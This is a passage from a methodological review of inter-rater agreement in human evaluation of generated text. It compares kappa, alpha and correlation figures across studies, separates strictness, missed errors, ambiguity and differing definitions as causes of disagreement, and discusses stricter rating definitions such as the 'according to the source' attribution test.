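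The raters' agreement exceeded chance by 7 percentage points out of a possible 14 on comprehensibility, and by 24 out of a possible 51 on attribution. In both cases, this was roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

A single rater's verdict on one summary is still more of a concern for attribution than for comprehensibility or grammar. But the raters separated good summaries from bad ones about equally well on attribution and comprehensibility, and less well on grammar. If 92% of the summaries had been fully attributable and alpha had stayed at 0.47, raw agreement on attribution would have been about 92% too.

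*SEAHORSE* attributes the lower agreement on the last three questions to their greater subjectivity and need for context, and says alpha follows a similar trend except on grammar. The alpha values support this only weakly, since only repetition among the first three questions is clearly ahead of attribution. A rater can settle a question about repetition by pointing to the repeated words. "Grammatically correct" is a stricter standard than it sounds. In one Russian example, a rater objected to a verb in the wrong aspect, an error that another reader could easily overlook or forgive.

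### A study in which the gap survives

Correcting for chance does not make agreement on factual ratings look better in every study. Su, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Read before Generate! Faithful Long Form Question Answering with Machine Reading*, built a system that writes paragraph-length answers to questions that people had typed into a search engine. They compared it with a rival system, and compared versions of it with and without particular components. Each comparison used 50 questions, with three raters for each answer. The 15 raters were researchers or students in computer science.

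The raters scored fluency, relevance and factual correctness from 1 to 3. For correctness, they had to check every factual statement against Wikipedia, other web pages and a reference answer. Su and colleagues then used Fleiss's kappa to measure whether the raters preferred the same system:

| Comparison | Fluency | Relevance | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system and rival | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
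| With and without the component that finds evidence | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| With and without the extra training | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The raters found it harder to agree on which answer was more accurate than on which was more fluent, and a narrow spread of scores can't explain this. The variance of the correctness scores was between 0.45 and 0.64 for the four versions tested, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for fluency. Disagreement between raters also adds to variance, so a better check is how often each system won or tied. The win and tie rates imply chance agreement of roughly 50% on correctness and 47% on fluency in the first comparison, and the two are also close in the others.

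One likely reason is that the raters could search the whole web, so two of them could rely on different pages. They could also miss errors. In an example from Su and colleagues, an answer about hyperthyroidism, an overactive thyroid, lists weight gain as the first symptom. The condition usually causes weight loss, but the answer received the top score for correctness. A rater who knew about the weight loss would probably have preferred a different answer from one who didn't.

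The last two comparisons were also between closely related systems, whose answers may have contained many of the same facts. This could explain why agreement on correctness fell from 0.47 to almost zero, but the raters still agreed well on fluency. Agreement on relevance was also low, and in the first comparison it was lower than agreement on correctness. Judging relevance requires no fact-checking, so some of the difficulty probably came from weighing the content of two long answers.

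### Studies that found no gap, or the reverse

Ondov, Xia and colleagues (2025) report almost the opposite in *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track*. TREC is a long-running series of shared tests for language technology, and in this track systems rewrote medical abstracts for the general public, one sentence at a time. Experts scored the results as −1, 0 or 1 on six qualities, and some scored the same three abstracts so that the organisers could measure agreement. Alpha for individual sentences was 0.88 for completeness and 0.81 for faithfulness to the abstract, but −0.03 for fluency.

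More than 98% of the fluency scores were perfect, so the low alpha for fluency doesn't mean that the experts had different ideas of good prose. If 2% of the scores were one step lower and no two raters marked down the same sentence, alpha would be −0.02. This is very close to the published value, so the few low scores evidently fell on different sentences.

The other exception was sentence simplicity, with an alpha of 0.17, and it had a different cause. The raters disagreed about how to score outputs that were too long overall but had short sentences. The following year, the organisers added a separate scale for brevity and dropped fluency.

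Faithfulness scores were also close to the maximum. In the same round of ratings, six systems and four human writers averaged about 95 out of 100 for faithfulness and 97 for fluency. If those averages also held for the three shared abstracts, the experts must have largely agreed on which few sentences misreported the source. The task made this easier, because a rater only had to compare a rewritten sentence with the original sentence and its abstract. But the sample is tiny, with only three sentences per abstract judged for accuracy, so a few obviously bad outputs could have produced much of the 0.81.

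A much larger study also found slightly better agreement on facts. Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two people rate each of 8,617 texts from 1 to 5. The texts covered six languages and five tasks, including translation, summarisation and question answering. The study measured agreement with an index that compares the variance between raters with the largest variance possible. Unlike kappa, this index does not depend on how much the texts differ, so it measures how close the raters' scores were on the 5-point scale.

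The agreement index averaged 0.80 for clarity and 0.85 for faithfulness, and it was at least as high for faithfulness as for clarity in all six datasets. The difference was largest for summaries of news articles, where the index was 0.68 for clarity and 0.82 for faithfulness. This is surprising because raters have to read the article to judge whether a summary is faithful. The average scores were similar, 4.15 for clarity and 4.21 for faithfulness, so a ceiling on one scale is unlikely to explain the difference. But some of the agreement may come from errors that both raters missed.

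Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond N-Grams*, studied summaries in eight languages. They first tried the four qualities from Fabbri and colleagues' SummEval, which are fluency, coherence, consistency and relevance, but agreement was close to zero on all four. They concluded that the raters struggled to tell the qualities apart, and switched to two broader ones. Coherence now covered grammar and readability, and completeness covered how well a summary captured the main ideas.

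The researchers also deliberately damaged a third of the new summaries to make their quality vary more, because the scores in an earlier collection had clustered together. To lower coherence, they replaced nouns and verbs with their dictionary forms and changed the order of sentences. To lower completeness, they swapped names for others from the article and inserted an unrelated sentence. Swapping names creates factual errors, so the completeness scale also partly measured factual consistency.

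With these changes, Mondshine and colleagues report an average alpha of 0.40 for coherence and 0.47 for completeness. A simple average across the eight languages gives 0.45 and 0.46. Completeness had the higher alpha in four languages, coherence in two, and they tied in two, so neither was clearly easier to agree on. Both values are probably higher than they would be for ordinary machine output, because scrambled summaries are easy to recognize as bad.

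### A result that depends on the coefficient

Agrahari, Kumar and Singh (2026), in *TRIDENT AND SHAKTI*, had four native speakers rate 800 Hindi texts, some written by people and some by language models. Their discussion highlights a value of 0.78 for factuality and 0.72 for fluency, which suggests that facts were easier to agree on. But the first is Krippendorff's alpha and the second is Fleiss's kappa. The full results are less clear:

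| Quality | Scale | Krippendorff's alpha | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Three points | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Factuality | Five points | 0.78 | 0.54 |

Agreement on fluency and consistency is about the same when measured by alpha, but much higher for fluency when measured by Fleiss's kappa. This may be because of the scales. Raters have more chances to differ by one point on a five-point scale, and Fleiss's kappa usually treats a one-point difference the same as a larger one, while alpha may have given it less weight. *CARD* (2026) compared a language model's scores with human scores on a five-point scale and reported an average of 0.38 for ordinary kappa and 0.62 for quadratic-weighted kappa.

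The Hindi figures have another problem. The raters also labelled each text as human or machine-written. For two-option labels like these, alpha and Fleiss's kappa should be almost identical if all four people rated all 800 texts, but Agrahari and colleagues report an alpha of 0.67 and a kappa of 0.54. This kappa also matches the one for factuality to three decimal places. There may be an explanation, such as missing ratings, but the study is weak evidence for either side.

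### The older case of machine translation

Long before CiteBench, many machine translation researchers used two five-point scales, for fluency and adequacy. Fluency ran from "incomprehensible" to "flawless English". Adequacy measured how much of the meaning of a human reference translation appeared in the machine translation, from "none" to "all". Adequacy closely resembles consistency in CiteBench, because both compare an output with a human-written text and give higher scores to outputs that cover more of it.

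The organisers of an annual translation workshop used this kind of rating in 2006 and, on a larger scale, in 2007. More than 100 people spent 330 hours on the second evaluation and made over 81,000 judgments, including rankings. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, concluded that judges had difficulty agreeing on both fluency and adequacy. The judges had no instructions on how to measure meaning or how many grammatical errors separated one level from the next, so many made up their own rules.

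The fluency and adequacy scores were also highly correlated. Callison-Burch and colleagues suspected that people could not really separate the two qualities, and that the distinction might even be false. If so, separate agreement figures for the two would partly measure the same overall impression twice. The organisers also asked judges to rank competing translations, and Denkowski (2010) notes that this produced higher agreement than either scale.

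Some translation researchers later took the opposite view from CiteBench. Slator's *Meta Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* describes a newer five-point scale that emphasises meaning because its developers considered fluency "much more subjective". Raters agreed more on this scale than with an older method with a continuous scale. But the developers changed both the quality being rated and the type of scale, so the higher agreement doesn't prove that meaning is easier to judge.

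### What separates the studies

The table summarizes the main results. Depending on the study, "readability" includes fluency, comprehensibility, clarity and coherence, and "factual quality" includes correctness, attribution, faithfulness and completeness. Only values in the same row are comparable.

| Study | Year | Raters | Scale | Coefficient | Readability | Factual quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
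| Funkquist and colleagues, A and C | 2022 | Authors | 1 to 5 | Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Funkquist and colleagues, B and C | 2022 | Authors | 1 to 5 | Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Su and colleagues, three comparisons | 2022 | Computer scientists and students | Preference, from scores of 1 to 3 | Fleiss's kappa | 0.65, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.47, 0.06, 0.08 |
| *SEAHORSE* | 2023 | Trained, full-time | Yes or no | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.49 (grammar 0.35) | 0.47 |
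| Ondov and colleagues | 2025 | Experts | −1 to 1 | Krippendorff's alpha | −0.03 | 0.81 |
| Mondshine and colleagues | 2025 | Crowd workers and students | 1 to 4 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Agrahari and colleagues | 2026 | Native speakers | 3 points for fluency, 5 for factuality | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Agrahari and colleagues | 2026 | Native speakers | The same | Fleiss's kappa | 0.72 | 0.54 |
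| Alam and colleagues | 2026 | Two per text | 1 to 5 | Agreement index based on variance | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The spread of scores explains much of the pattern, with Su and colleagues' results the clear exception. Consistency scores in CiteBench were mostly near 2, and fluency scores in the TREC study were nearly all perfect. In both studies, the quality with the narrower spread had the lower coefficient. The summaries in SEAHORSE differed greatly in attribution, from 27% "Yes" answers for the weakest model to 71% for the best, so raters had a fair chance to show they could tell them apart.

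Agreement may also depend on how much text a rater has to check. It was highest for faithfulness, where raters compared single sentences with a short abstract, and lowest for correctness, where they had to search the web. SEAHORSE, where raters checked each summary against one article, falls in between. CiteBench is an exception. Its raters had only a short reference text to read but still agreed poorly, perhaps because they also had to judge omissions.

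Expertise is a poor predictor of agreement between raters. The CiteBench raters knew their field well, and so presumably did the five experts who rated answers about company reports for *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025). In the financial study, scores differed more between raters than between outputs. The medical track and SEAHORSE trained their raters on the specific task, which may help more than general knowledge of the subject. However, they also used simple scales with two or three main options, so the effect of training is hard to isolate.

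None of these studies varied one of these conditions while keeping the rest the same. A study could do this fairly easily, for example by having the same people rate the same summaries once against the full article and once against only the relevant paragraph.

### When nearly every text is fluent

Modern language models rarely write badly, and this alone can push kappa for readability towards zero. In *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026), raters gave generated test sentences an average fluency score of 4.53 out of 5, with a standard deviation of only 0.56. The researchers judged kappa unsuitable for such scores and instead reported that 97.7% of pairs of ratings were within one point of each other.

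Chance could produce almost the same figure. If nobody gave a score below 3, the published average and standard deviation imply about 56% fives, 41% fours and 3% threes. If such scores were paired at random, 96% of the pairs would differ by at most one point.

Agreement on fluency can still be high when outputs differ enough. In *SocialPersona* (2026), three trained raters scored 30 replies from dialogue systems, and alpha was 0.79 for fluency and 0.65 for coverage of the relevant information. But more studies will probably find, as the TREC organisers did, that kappa is higher for facts than for fluency. This would not mean that people have become worse at judging prose, or that facts have become easy to judge.

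Factual ratings may eventually have the same problem. In the TREC study, a system based on a version of GPT-3.5 averaged 96.6 out of 100 for faithfulness, while the four human writers averaged 96.3. As such systems make fewer errors, kappa for consistency will depend more on a few faulty outputs and on whether both raters notice them.

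## What low agreement does and does not show about raters' definitions

A low kappa doesn't show why two raters disagreed. Funkquist and colleagues suspected a loose definition, which would leave raters with different notions of consistency. But at least four other causes can lower kappa, and a stricter definition would do little about some of them.

### Five explanations and their predictions

Raters in CiteBench may have had different notions of the quality they were scoring, because the scale doesn't define a "key" aspect and puts omissions and misstatements on the same level. One rater could reasonably treat it as a test of coverage and another as a test of accuracy. Each would probably give the same scores a month later, but they would disagree with each other, mainly about one kind of output, such as accurate sentences that leave out most of the reference text.

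Raters can also share a definition but differ in strictness. For example, both may notice the same two omissions, but one takes off one point and the other takes off two. One rater's scores are then almost always lower, so kappa falls while the correlation stays high. CiteBench directly supports this explanation, since its rater C was stricter than rater A. But strictness can depend partly on how the scale is defined. If C was harsher because the scale doesn't specify how many omissions count as "a few", clearer levels might help even though both raters understood consistency in the same way.

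Raters can also disagree because some of them miss an error. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a doctoral thesis on human evaluation, Amidei (2021) asked people whether a paragraph answered a given question. One paragraph described the Palace of the Four Winds, but the question was about the "Palace of Four Windows". Some judges accepted it because they had not noticed the difference, and a better definition of "answers the question" would not have helped them. Such a judge may well notice the difference on a second reading, and will probably agree at once when somebody points it out. However, a rater who lacks the relevant knowledge may miss the same error every time, so stable scores don't rule out missed errors.

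Sometimes the text itself allows more than one reading. Another of Amidei's paragraphs stated that an illustrated French Bible was printed in Paris, and the question asked where it was first published. One judge refused to assume that it was first published where it was printed, but others thought this obvious. Neither side had overlooked anything, so this kind of disagreement should persist after discussion and recur with other raters.

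Finally, kappa may be low because the outputs are too similar for raters to tell apart. The raters' scores then differ by only a few points, and more varied outputs would raise kappa even if the raters did nothing differently.

| Cause | Pattern in the scores | The same rater scores again | The raters compare reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different notions | They split on one kind of output | Mostly the same scores | Each understands the other's score but keeps their own |
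| Different strictness | One is lower nearly everywhere, with a high correlation | Mostly the same scores | They name the same faults |
| Missed errors | They split on outputs that contain errors | Some scores change | They agree quickly |
| Ambiguous text | They split on particular passages, as other raters do | Scores may hold or waver | The disagreement survives |
| Similar outputs | They differ by few points, mostly on one or two levels | Small changes at most | They have little to discuss |

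The causes of disagreement can vary between qualities even when the same people do the rating. Amidei traced disagreement about fluency mainly to style and taste. Disagreement about whether a paragraph answered the question came from background knowledge, personal assumptions, inferences and attention to detail. For grammar, the main causes were distraction and misunderstood guidelines. One judge marked a question as ungrammatical because they preferred British English. The guidelines already clearly told judges not to penalise such differences, so a stricter rule would not have helped.

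### Two causes with the same kappa

Suppose three raters, P, Q and R, score the same twelve outputs for consistency with a reference text. The outputs are of four kinds, three of each, and each rater gives the same score to all three outputs of a kind.

| Kind of output | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and accurate | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Complete but vague | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Complete, with one false statement | 3 | 2 | 2 |
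| Accurate, with a key point missing | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Rater Q has the same priorities as rater P but always gives one point less. Rater R is exactly as strict as P on average, but penalizes false statements more and omissions less.

Each rater's scores have a variance of 0.5. For P and Q, the covariance is also 0.5 and the averages are one point apart, so quadratic-weighted kappa is 2 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.50. For P and R, the averages are equal but the covariance is 0.25, so kappa is 2 × 0.25 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.50. The two pairs would look identical in a paper that reported only kappa.

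In the score table for P and Q, every output lies one step off the diagonal, on the same side. In the table for P and R, six outputs lie on the diagonal, three lie on one side of it, and three lie on the other.

P and R could also have produced these scores because each missed some errors. Suppose each of the six outputs they dispute contains one false statement, and P noticed it only in the three that P scored lower, while R noticed it only in the other three. The score table, averages and correlation would be unchanged, so we would need other information to distinguish missed errors from different definitions.

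| | P and Q, different strictness | P and R, different notions | P and R, missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average scores | 3 and 2 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Exact agreement | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| The same rater scores again | No change | No change | Some scores change |
| Reasons for a disputed score | The same fault | An omission matters more to one, a false statement to the other | Only one mentions the false statement |

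Researchers can calculate averages and correlation from the scores they already have, and these would be enough to identify Q as the stricter rater. Distinguishing between the two explanations for P and R requires a second round of scoring or a record of the raters' reasons. Sorting the disputed outputs by their faults would also help, if somebody has checked the outputs carefully enough to identify those faults.

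### Correlation beside agreement

In *Agreement is overrated*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) argue that researchers should report correlation as well as agreement. They examined 135 papers with human evaluations from text generation conferences between 2008 and 2018. Only 24 reported any measure of agreement, and most of the reported values were below the usual standard in content analysis. Applying that standard would mean discarding most of the data.

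Amidei and colleagues think this would be a mistake. People differ in background and in how they interpret language, so they can hold different but equally valid opinions about whether a text is fluent or useful. Amidei and colleagues think it matters more that raters are consistent relative to each other, so that one rater's scores help predict another's.

One of their three case studies uses Flickr-8k, in which three experts scored the correctness of 5,822 image descriptions from 1 to 4. This task resembles judging factual consistency with the image as the source. Fleiss's kappa was 0.52, which many researchers would consider too low. But when the experts disagreed, the second systematically gave higher scores than the first, and the third gave higher scores than the second. The average correlation between pairs of experts was 0.98. This looks much more like a difference in strictness than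 three different notions of a correct description.

The contrast between 0.52 and 0.98 is partly due to the choice of coefficients. The usual version of Fleiss's kappa counts even a one-point difference as a complete disagreement. The correlation is Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which leaves out any pair of outputs that either rater scored equally. Gamma is the share of the remaining pairs that both raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

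Suppose two raters judge 100 outputs as acceptable or not. Both accept 50, both reject 25, and only the stricter one rejects the other 25. Kappa is 0.50 and an ordinary correlation is 0.58, but gamma is 1 because all the disagreements are in the same direction. Gamma is therefore good at detecting a strictness gap, but a value near 1 doesn't mean the raters are interchangeable.

The standard objection to correlation is that it measures association rather than agreement. Amidei and colleagues quote this objection from the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, and James also makes it.

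This matters whenever a paper reports absolute scores, as CiteBench does. Its three raters divided the 150 outputs among themselves, so each system's average depends partly on who scored its outputs. Suppose C gave scores one point lower than the others did, and rated 19 of one system's 50 outputs but 14 of another's. This would lower the first system's average by 0.10 relative to the second's. A random division could easily be that uneven, and 0.10 is the whole difference in consistency between LexRank and the network with extra training. A high correlation between the raters would not reveal this problem.

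Correlation also falls, as kappa does, when the outputs are so alike that their scores hardly vary. Its main use here is to separate differences in strictness from other causes of low agreement. Amidei and colleagues recommend using it alongside agreement, not instead of it, and suggest having raters score the same outputs again where possible.

### Measuring raters against themselves

A second round of scoring helps distinguish differences in definition from slips, because a rater's notion of consistency should stay much the same between rounds while their slips should vary. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Consistency is Key* that researchers should measure how well raters agree with themselves as well as with each other, and found that few studies report self-agreement.

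The comparison can be made roughly quantitative. Suppose that the variance in a rater's scores has three parts. *Q* comes from differences in quality that both raters see, *D* comes from the rater's own stable way of judging particular outputs, and *E* comes from slips. If the raters are equally strict and their scores vary equally, then

κ between two raters ≈ *Q* / (*Q* + *D* + *E*)

κ for one rater scoring twice ≈ (*Q* + *D*) / (*Q* + *D* + *E*)

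The difference between the raters' kappa with each other and each rater's kappa with their own earlier scores is the share of the variance due to stable differences between raters. The difference between a rater's kappa with their own earlier scores and 1 is the share due to slips. If P and R have different definitions and never slip, each will reach a kappa of 1 with their own earlier scores. If slips cause all their disagreement, each should agree with themselves only about as well as with the other, at around 0.50. If the texts are ambiguous, the result depends on whether each rater keeps to one reading or switches between two.

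In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) measured raters' agreement with themselves and with each other. Five experts in AI for chemistry scored answers to 30 questions from ChatInvent, an assistant that the drug company AstraZeneca uses in its research. They judged four qualities, each with three possible labels. Five of the questions appeared twice, and the experts gave the same score the second time in 82% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. The average weighted kappa between two different experts was 0.59.

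By the rough calculation above, stable differences between the experts account for about 0.10 of the variance and slips for about 0.31. Most of the disagreement between the experts would therefore come from slips, which would also make a single expert's repeated scores differ. This result is based on only five repeated questions. The value of 0.59 also pools the four qualities, which makes it higher than the average for the separate qualities. Tang and colleagues' study of news summaries provides similar evidence, as its workers changed their own scores by nearly a point after a week.

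The experts may also have remembered some of their first answers, which would make them look more consistent than they were. Amidei's thesis discusses the trade-off in choosing how long to wait before raters score an output again. Raters may remember their score if they see the output again in the same session, but weeks later they may have learned something or talked to a colleague, which may have changed their notion of the quality they are rating.

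Granqvist and colleagues also found that different qualities had low agreement for different reasons. Fleiss's kappa was 0.63 for completeness, but between 0.12 and 0.27 for relevance, structural clarity and scope adherence (whether the assistant kept to its intended role). For relevance and clarity, the experts' majority label was never the lowest one, so the low values largely reflect a narrow spread of labels. For scope adherence, individual experts marked anywhere from 1 to 13 of the 30 answers as below target. The researchers attribute this to different interpretations of the instructions.

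They may be right, but the counts alone would also fit a difference in strictness. If the most lenient expert gave their only low mark to an answer that everyone else also marked down, the five may have ranked the answers similarly but used different thresholds for a low mark. The full set of scores could show whether they did.

### Reasons, and disagreement that survives them

Written reasons can show whether a rater missed a flaw or considered it unimportant, which a second round of scoring can't. Granqvist and colleagues compared the experts' majority vote with the judgments of a language model, which was stricter about completeness in seven cases. In four of these, the model withheld full marks because a table lacked a column. In two of those four, an expert mentioned the same missing column in a written justification but still called the answer complete. The expert had noticed the omission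 but didn't think it mattered, so a clearer definition of "complete" might well have changed the score.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, used raters' reasons for their labels to separate mistakes from genuine differences of interpretation. Four raters read 500 pairs of short texts and decided whether the second text followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and gave a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they judged whether each of the 1,933 unsigned reasons, including their own, made sense for its label.

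| Labels kept | Krippendorff's alpha | Different labels per pair of texts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those whose own author still approved | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Those that at least two of the other three raters approved | 0.69 | 1.28 |

The raters did not approve about 11% of their own reasons, and removing the corresponding labels alone raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. A good part of the disagreement therefore came from judgments that the raters themselves no longer supported. Removing labels that most other raters rejected raised alpha further, to 0.69, but this is weaker evidence because doing so almost automatically leaves labels that people agree on. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also chose texts that earlier raters had disagreed about, so the amount of disagreement is not typical.

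Some pairs of texts kept more than one label that a majority of raters accepted. In one pair, the price of a newspaper insert could be "as low as 5 or 6 cents" in the first text and as high as $5 in the second. One rater called this a contradiction and later withdrew the label, but two of the other three accepted the reason given for it. The rater's change of mind shows that it isn't always obvious which judgments are mistakes.

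Raters' reasons can also show that they were judging different things. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, found that raters who gave different labels had often judged the truth of different content in the same text. In about 13% of their items, raters gave the same label but understood the text differently, so agreement can hide such differences too. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that raters who reason similarly are very likely to choose the same label. This supports collecting reasons, although people may partly choose a reason to fit a label they have already picked.

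Some researchers would prefer to keep any disagreement that remains after all this. Plank, in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), uses the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. James similarly recommends that papers report how widely labels vary as well as an agreement coefficient, and suggests that a single correct answer may not suit subjective tasks.

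The argument is strongest for qualities that depend on the reader. A statistician's 5 and a layperson's 1 for the same technical passage can both be correct, and an average of 3 describes neither reader's experience. The argument is weaker for factual consistency, because a rater who accepts an output with the wrong year has made a mistake. But many claims are less clear-cut. If half of a group of careful readers think that "effective" exaggerates a trial's results and half don't, that split is useful information about how people will understand the output.

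A consistent pattern of disagreement doesn't prove that both sides are right. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the *VariErr NLI* judgments with a statistical model that separated the effects of the texts, the people who wrote the reasons and the people who judged them. Some raters consistently accepted particular colleagues' reasons more often, even after adjusting for each judge's strictness. Chew and colleagues see this as evidence of different interpretations, but point out that two raters may agree because they use the same shortcut, such as relying on shared words. One group may also know more than another.

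In the same analysis, strictness varied slightly more between judges than how easy the reasons were to accept varied between texts. This estimate is rough because there were only four judges, but it suggests that strictness can be a large source of disagreement even when people are given written reasons.

### The test applied to CiteBench

Chew and colleagues warn that the causes of disagreement are hard to separate when a study has few raters, few repeated ratings and little overlap between raters. CiteBench has all three problems, and Funkquist and colleagues did not publish its score tables, each rater's average, any correlations, repeated scores or the raters' reasons.

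Both sets of 25 outputs came from the same pool, so causes that lie in the outputs, such as ambiguity or a narrow spread, should have lowered kappa by similar amounts for both pairs of raters. If the difference between 0.18 and 0.42 is real, it would suggest that the cause lies with the raters. A and C may have defined consistency differently, one may have been much stricter than the other, or A may have missed more than B did. But with so few outputs, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance, and the two sets may also have differed in difficulty.

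The low kappa is therefore compatible with a loose definition but is not good evidence for one. The gaps in the scale's wording are better evidence, and they would justify a clearer definition even if kappa had been high.

The data already collected could answer part of the question. Two consistency scores for each of 50 outputs are enough to calculate averages, correlations and score tables. Labelling each output as incomplete, false or both could show whether A and C disagreed mainly about one kind of problem. To find out how often the raters missed something, they would have to score some of the outputs again.

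## Stricter definitions and smaller units of judgment

Researchers can tighten a loose definition, such as the one in CiteBench, in three main ways:

- They can fix the standard and the allowed inferences. The instructions then name the text that raters must compare the output with, and explain how much outside knowledge raters may use.
- They can replace levels with yes/no questions. Raters no longer have to decide whether an error costs one point or two, only whether there is one.
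- They can have raters judge claims one by one. Each clause or sentence gets its own verdict, and the researchers combine the verdicts into a score.

Studies often combine these methods, so it is hard to tell which of them helped.

Rating instructions are often loose. Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024), in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, searched three leading conferences from 2020 to 2022 and found 677 papers related to human evaluation. Only 202 included the rating instructions. Students checked 227 sets of instructions from these papers and found flaws in 77%. The most common flaws were ambiguous definitions of the task and rating scales with unexplained criteria or levels.

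To illustrate the flaws, Ruan and colleagues wrote a faulty guideline for ranking summaries of film reviews. Raters see a human-written reference summary and three machine-written ones, but aren't told whether to judge the summaries against the film reviews or the reference. Two raters could therefore use different standards without realising it. Ruan and colleagues also count needlessly rigid or complicated instructions as a flaw, so making a guideline stricter does not always improve it. Their review covers only the wording of instructions and doesn't show how much these flaws lower agreement.

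### The "according to the source" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) define consistency with a source text much more exactly in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement is attributable to a source if an ordinary reader would accept it after the words "According to the source". For example, if a source gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968, the statement "Harrison was 25 when the album came out" is attributable, even though his age is not in the source.

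The test allows this sort of arithmetic but no added details. If the source says only that the New York subway opened in 1904, "it opened in late 1904" fails. Raters also ignore whether the source is right, so a false statement passes if the source supports it.

Some sentences need another step first. "He was 25" can't pass or fail until the reader knows who "he" is and when he was 25. Rashkin and colleagues therefore divided the task in two:

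1. The rater sees the output and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and answers whether all of the information is interpretable, meaning clear enough to understand.
2. If the answer is yes, the source appears, and the rater answers whether it fully supports all of the information in the output.

Raters first judged the output without seeing the source, because readers who have seen the source tend to fill in whatever the output leaves unclear. Interpretability overlaps with readability but is narrower. A clumsy sentence passes if its meaning is clear, but a well-written summary fails if it refers to "the project" without naming it.

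Nine full-time raters in Hyderabad, India, began with a pilot of 50 to 100 outputs and wrote a justification for every rating. The researchers looked for common mistakes, gave feedback, and revised the instructions. Later they inspected some of the ratings, ruled on difficult cases the raters had collected, and added recurring ones to the instructions.

Five raters then judged each output. The outputs were news summaries (CNN/DailyMail), replies in conversations (QReCC and Wizard of Wikipedia) and descriptions of tables (ToTTo).

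| Dataset | Interpretable, raw agreement | Interpretable, alpha | Attributable, raw agreement | Attributable, alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 80% | 0.46 | 89% | 0.69 |
| QReCC | 96% | 0.91 | 89% | 0.76 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 93% | 0.60 | 88% | 0.79 |
| ToTTo | 95% | 0.84 | 92% | 0.74 |

Alpha for attribution was between 0.69 and 0.79 on all four datasets, which is high for a factual rating. Alpha for interpretability was higher on two datasets and lower on the other two. It was lower for Wizard of Wikipedia because almost every reply was interpretable, which raises the agreement expected by chance. For news summaries, the figures imply similar chance agreement for both ratings, about 63% for interpretability and 65% for attribution, so the lower alpha reflects more disagreement about whether a summary was clear than about whether the article supported it.

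Two of the authors also rated 50 outputs from each of two datasets as experts and settled their differences by discussion. On the news summaries, alpha between the regular raters and these experts was 0.61 for attribution but −0.04 for interpretability. The regular raters agreed moderately well with each other about which summaries were clear, but no better than chance with the experts, who had designed the question. The experts were usually stricter. For example, they rejected a summary in which a "Dr Russell" promises that anyone can improve their "tasting skills" in four hours, presumably because it leaves out what people would be tasting. On QReCC, alpha with the experts was 0.54 for both questions.

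These results are encouraging, but they do not isolate the effect of the stricter definition, because no group of raters used a looser one for comparison. Yes/no questions, long practice and regular feedback may also have raised agreement. The raters judged attribution only for outputs they had already found interpretable, and they could set aside faulty or highly technical items, so they skipped some of the hardest cases. *SEAHORSE* later used the same idea of attribution with trained, full-time raters, and its alpha was only 0.47.

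Practice probably helped too. A project lead checked samples of the news summary ratings at several stages, and the share judged correct rose from 67% to 87%, 94% and then 100%. The first check covered only about five ratings, so the 67% figure is uncertain.

A strict rule can also give raters new things to disagree about. One reply in QReCC named Ann Veneman, but its source referred only to "Veneman" and "she". Three of the five raters decided that the source did not fully support the reply. Rashkin and colleagues found they needed rules for when a surname is enough to identify someone.

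### When only the wording changes

A cleaner test would have the same raters score the same outputs under a loose and a strict definition. Han and Kim (2026) did this in *Agreement Without Alignment*, with five language models as judges. They split the rating instructions into separate criteria and used a fixed rule to select the ones on which the judges disagreed most often. One of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote only those criteria to make them clearer. No step used human ratings.

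Rewriting the disputed criteria raised alpha among the judges from 0.58 to about 0.65, averaged over four qualities, on news summaries from Fabbri and colleagues' SummEval. The judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change. Rewriting the same number of other criteria, chosen at random, produced little of the increase, so clarifying the disputed criteria mattered. Listing the criteria separately, without rewriting them, lowered alpha slightly, to 0.56. The rewriting had no clear effect on agreement among the judges on two other datasets, one of medical conversations and one of general dialogue.

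Language models may respond to clearer wording differently from people. The experts had also rated the summaries under the original instructions, so a clearer definition could measure something slightly different from what they had scored. Even so, the SummEval result showed higher reliability with no sign of higher validity.

### Judging clauses instead of whole summaries

In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) changed the size of the unit that raters judge. They had reviewed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more. Only 44 of these used human raters for the long summaries, who usually judged the whole text at once, and only 12 of the 44 reported rater agreement.

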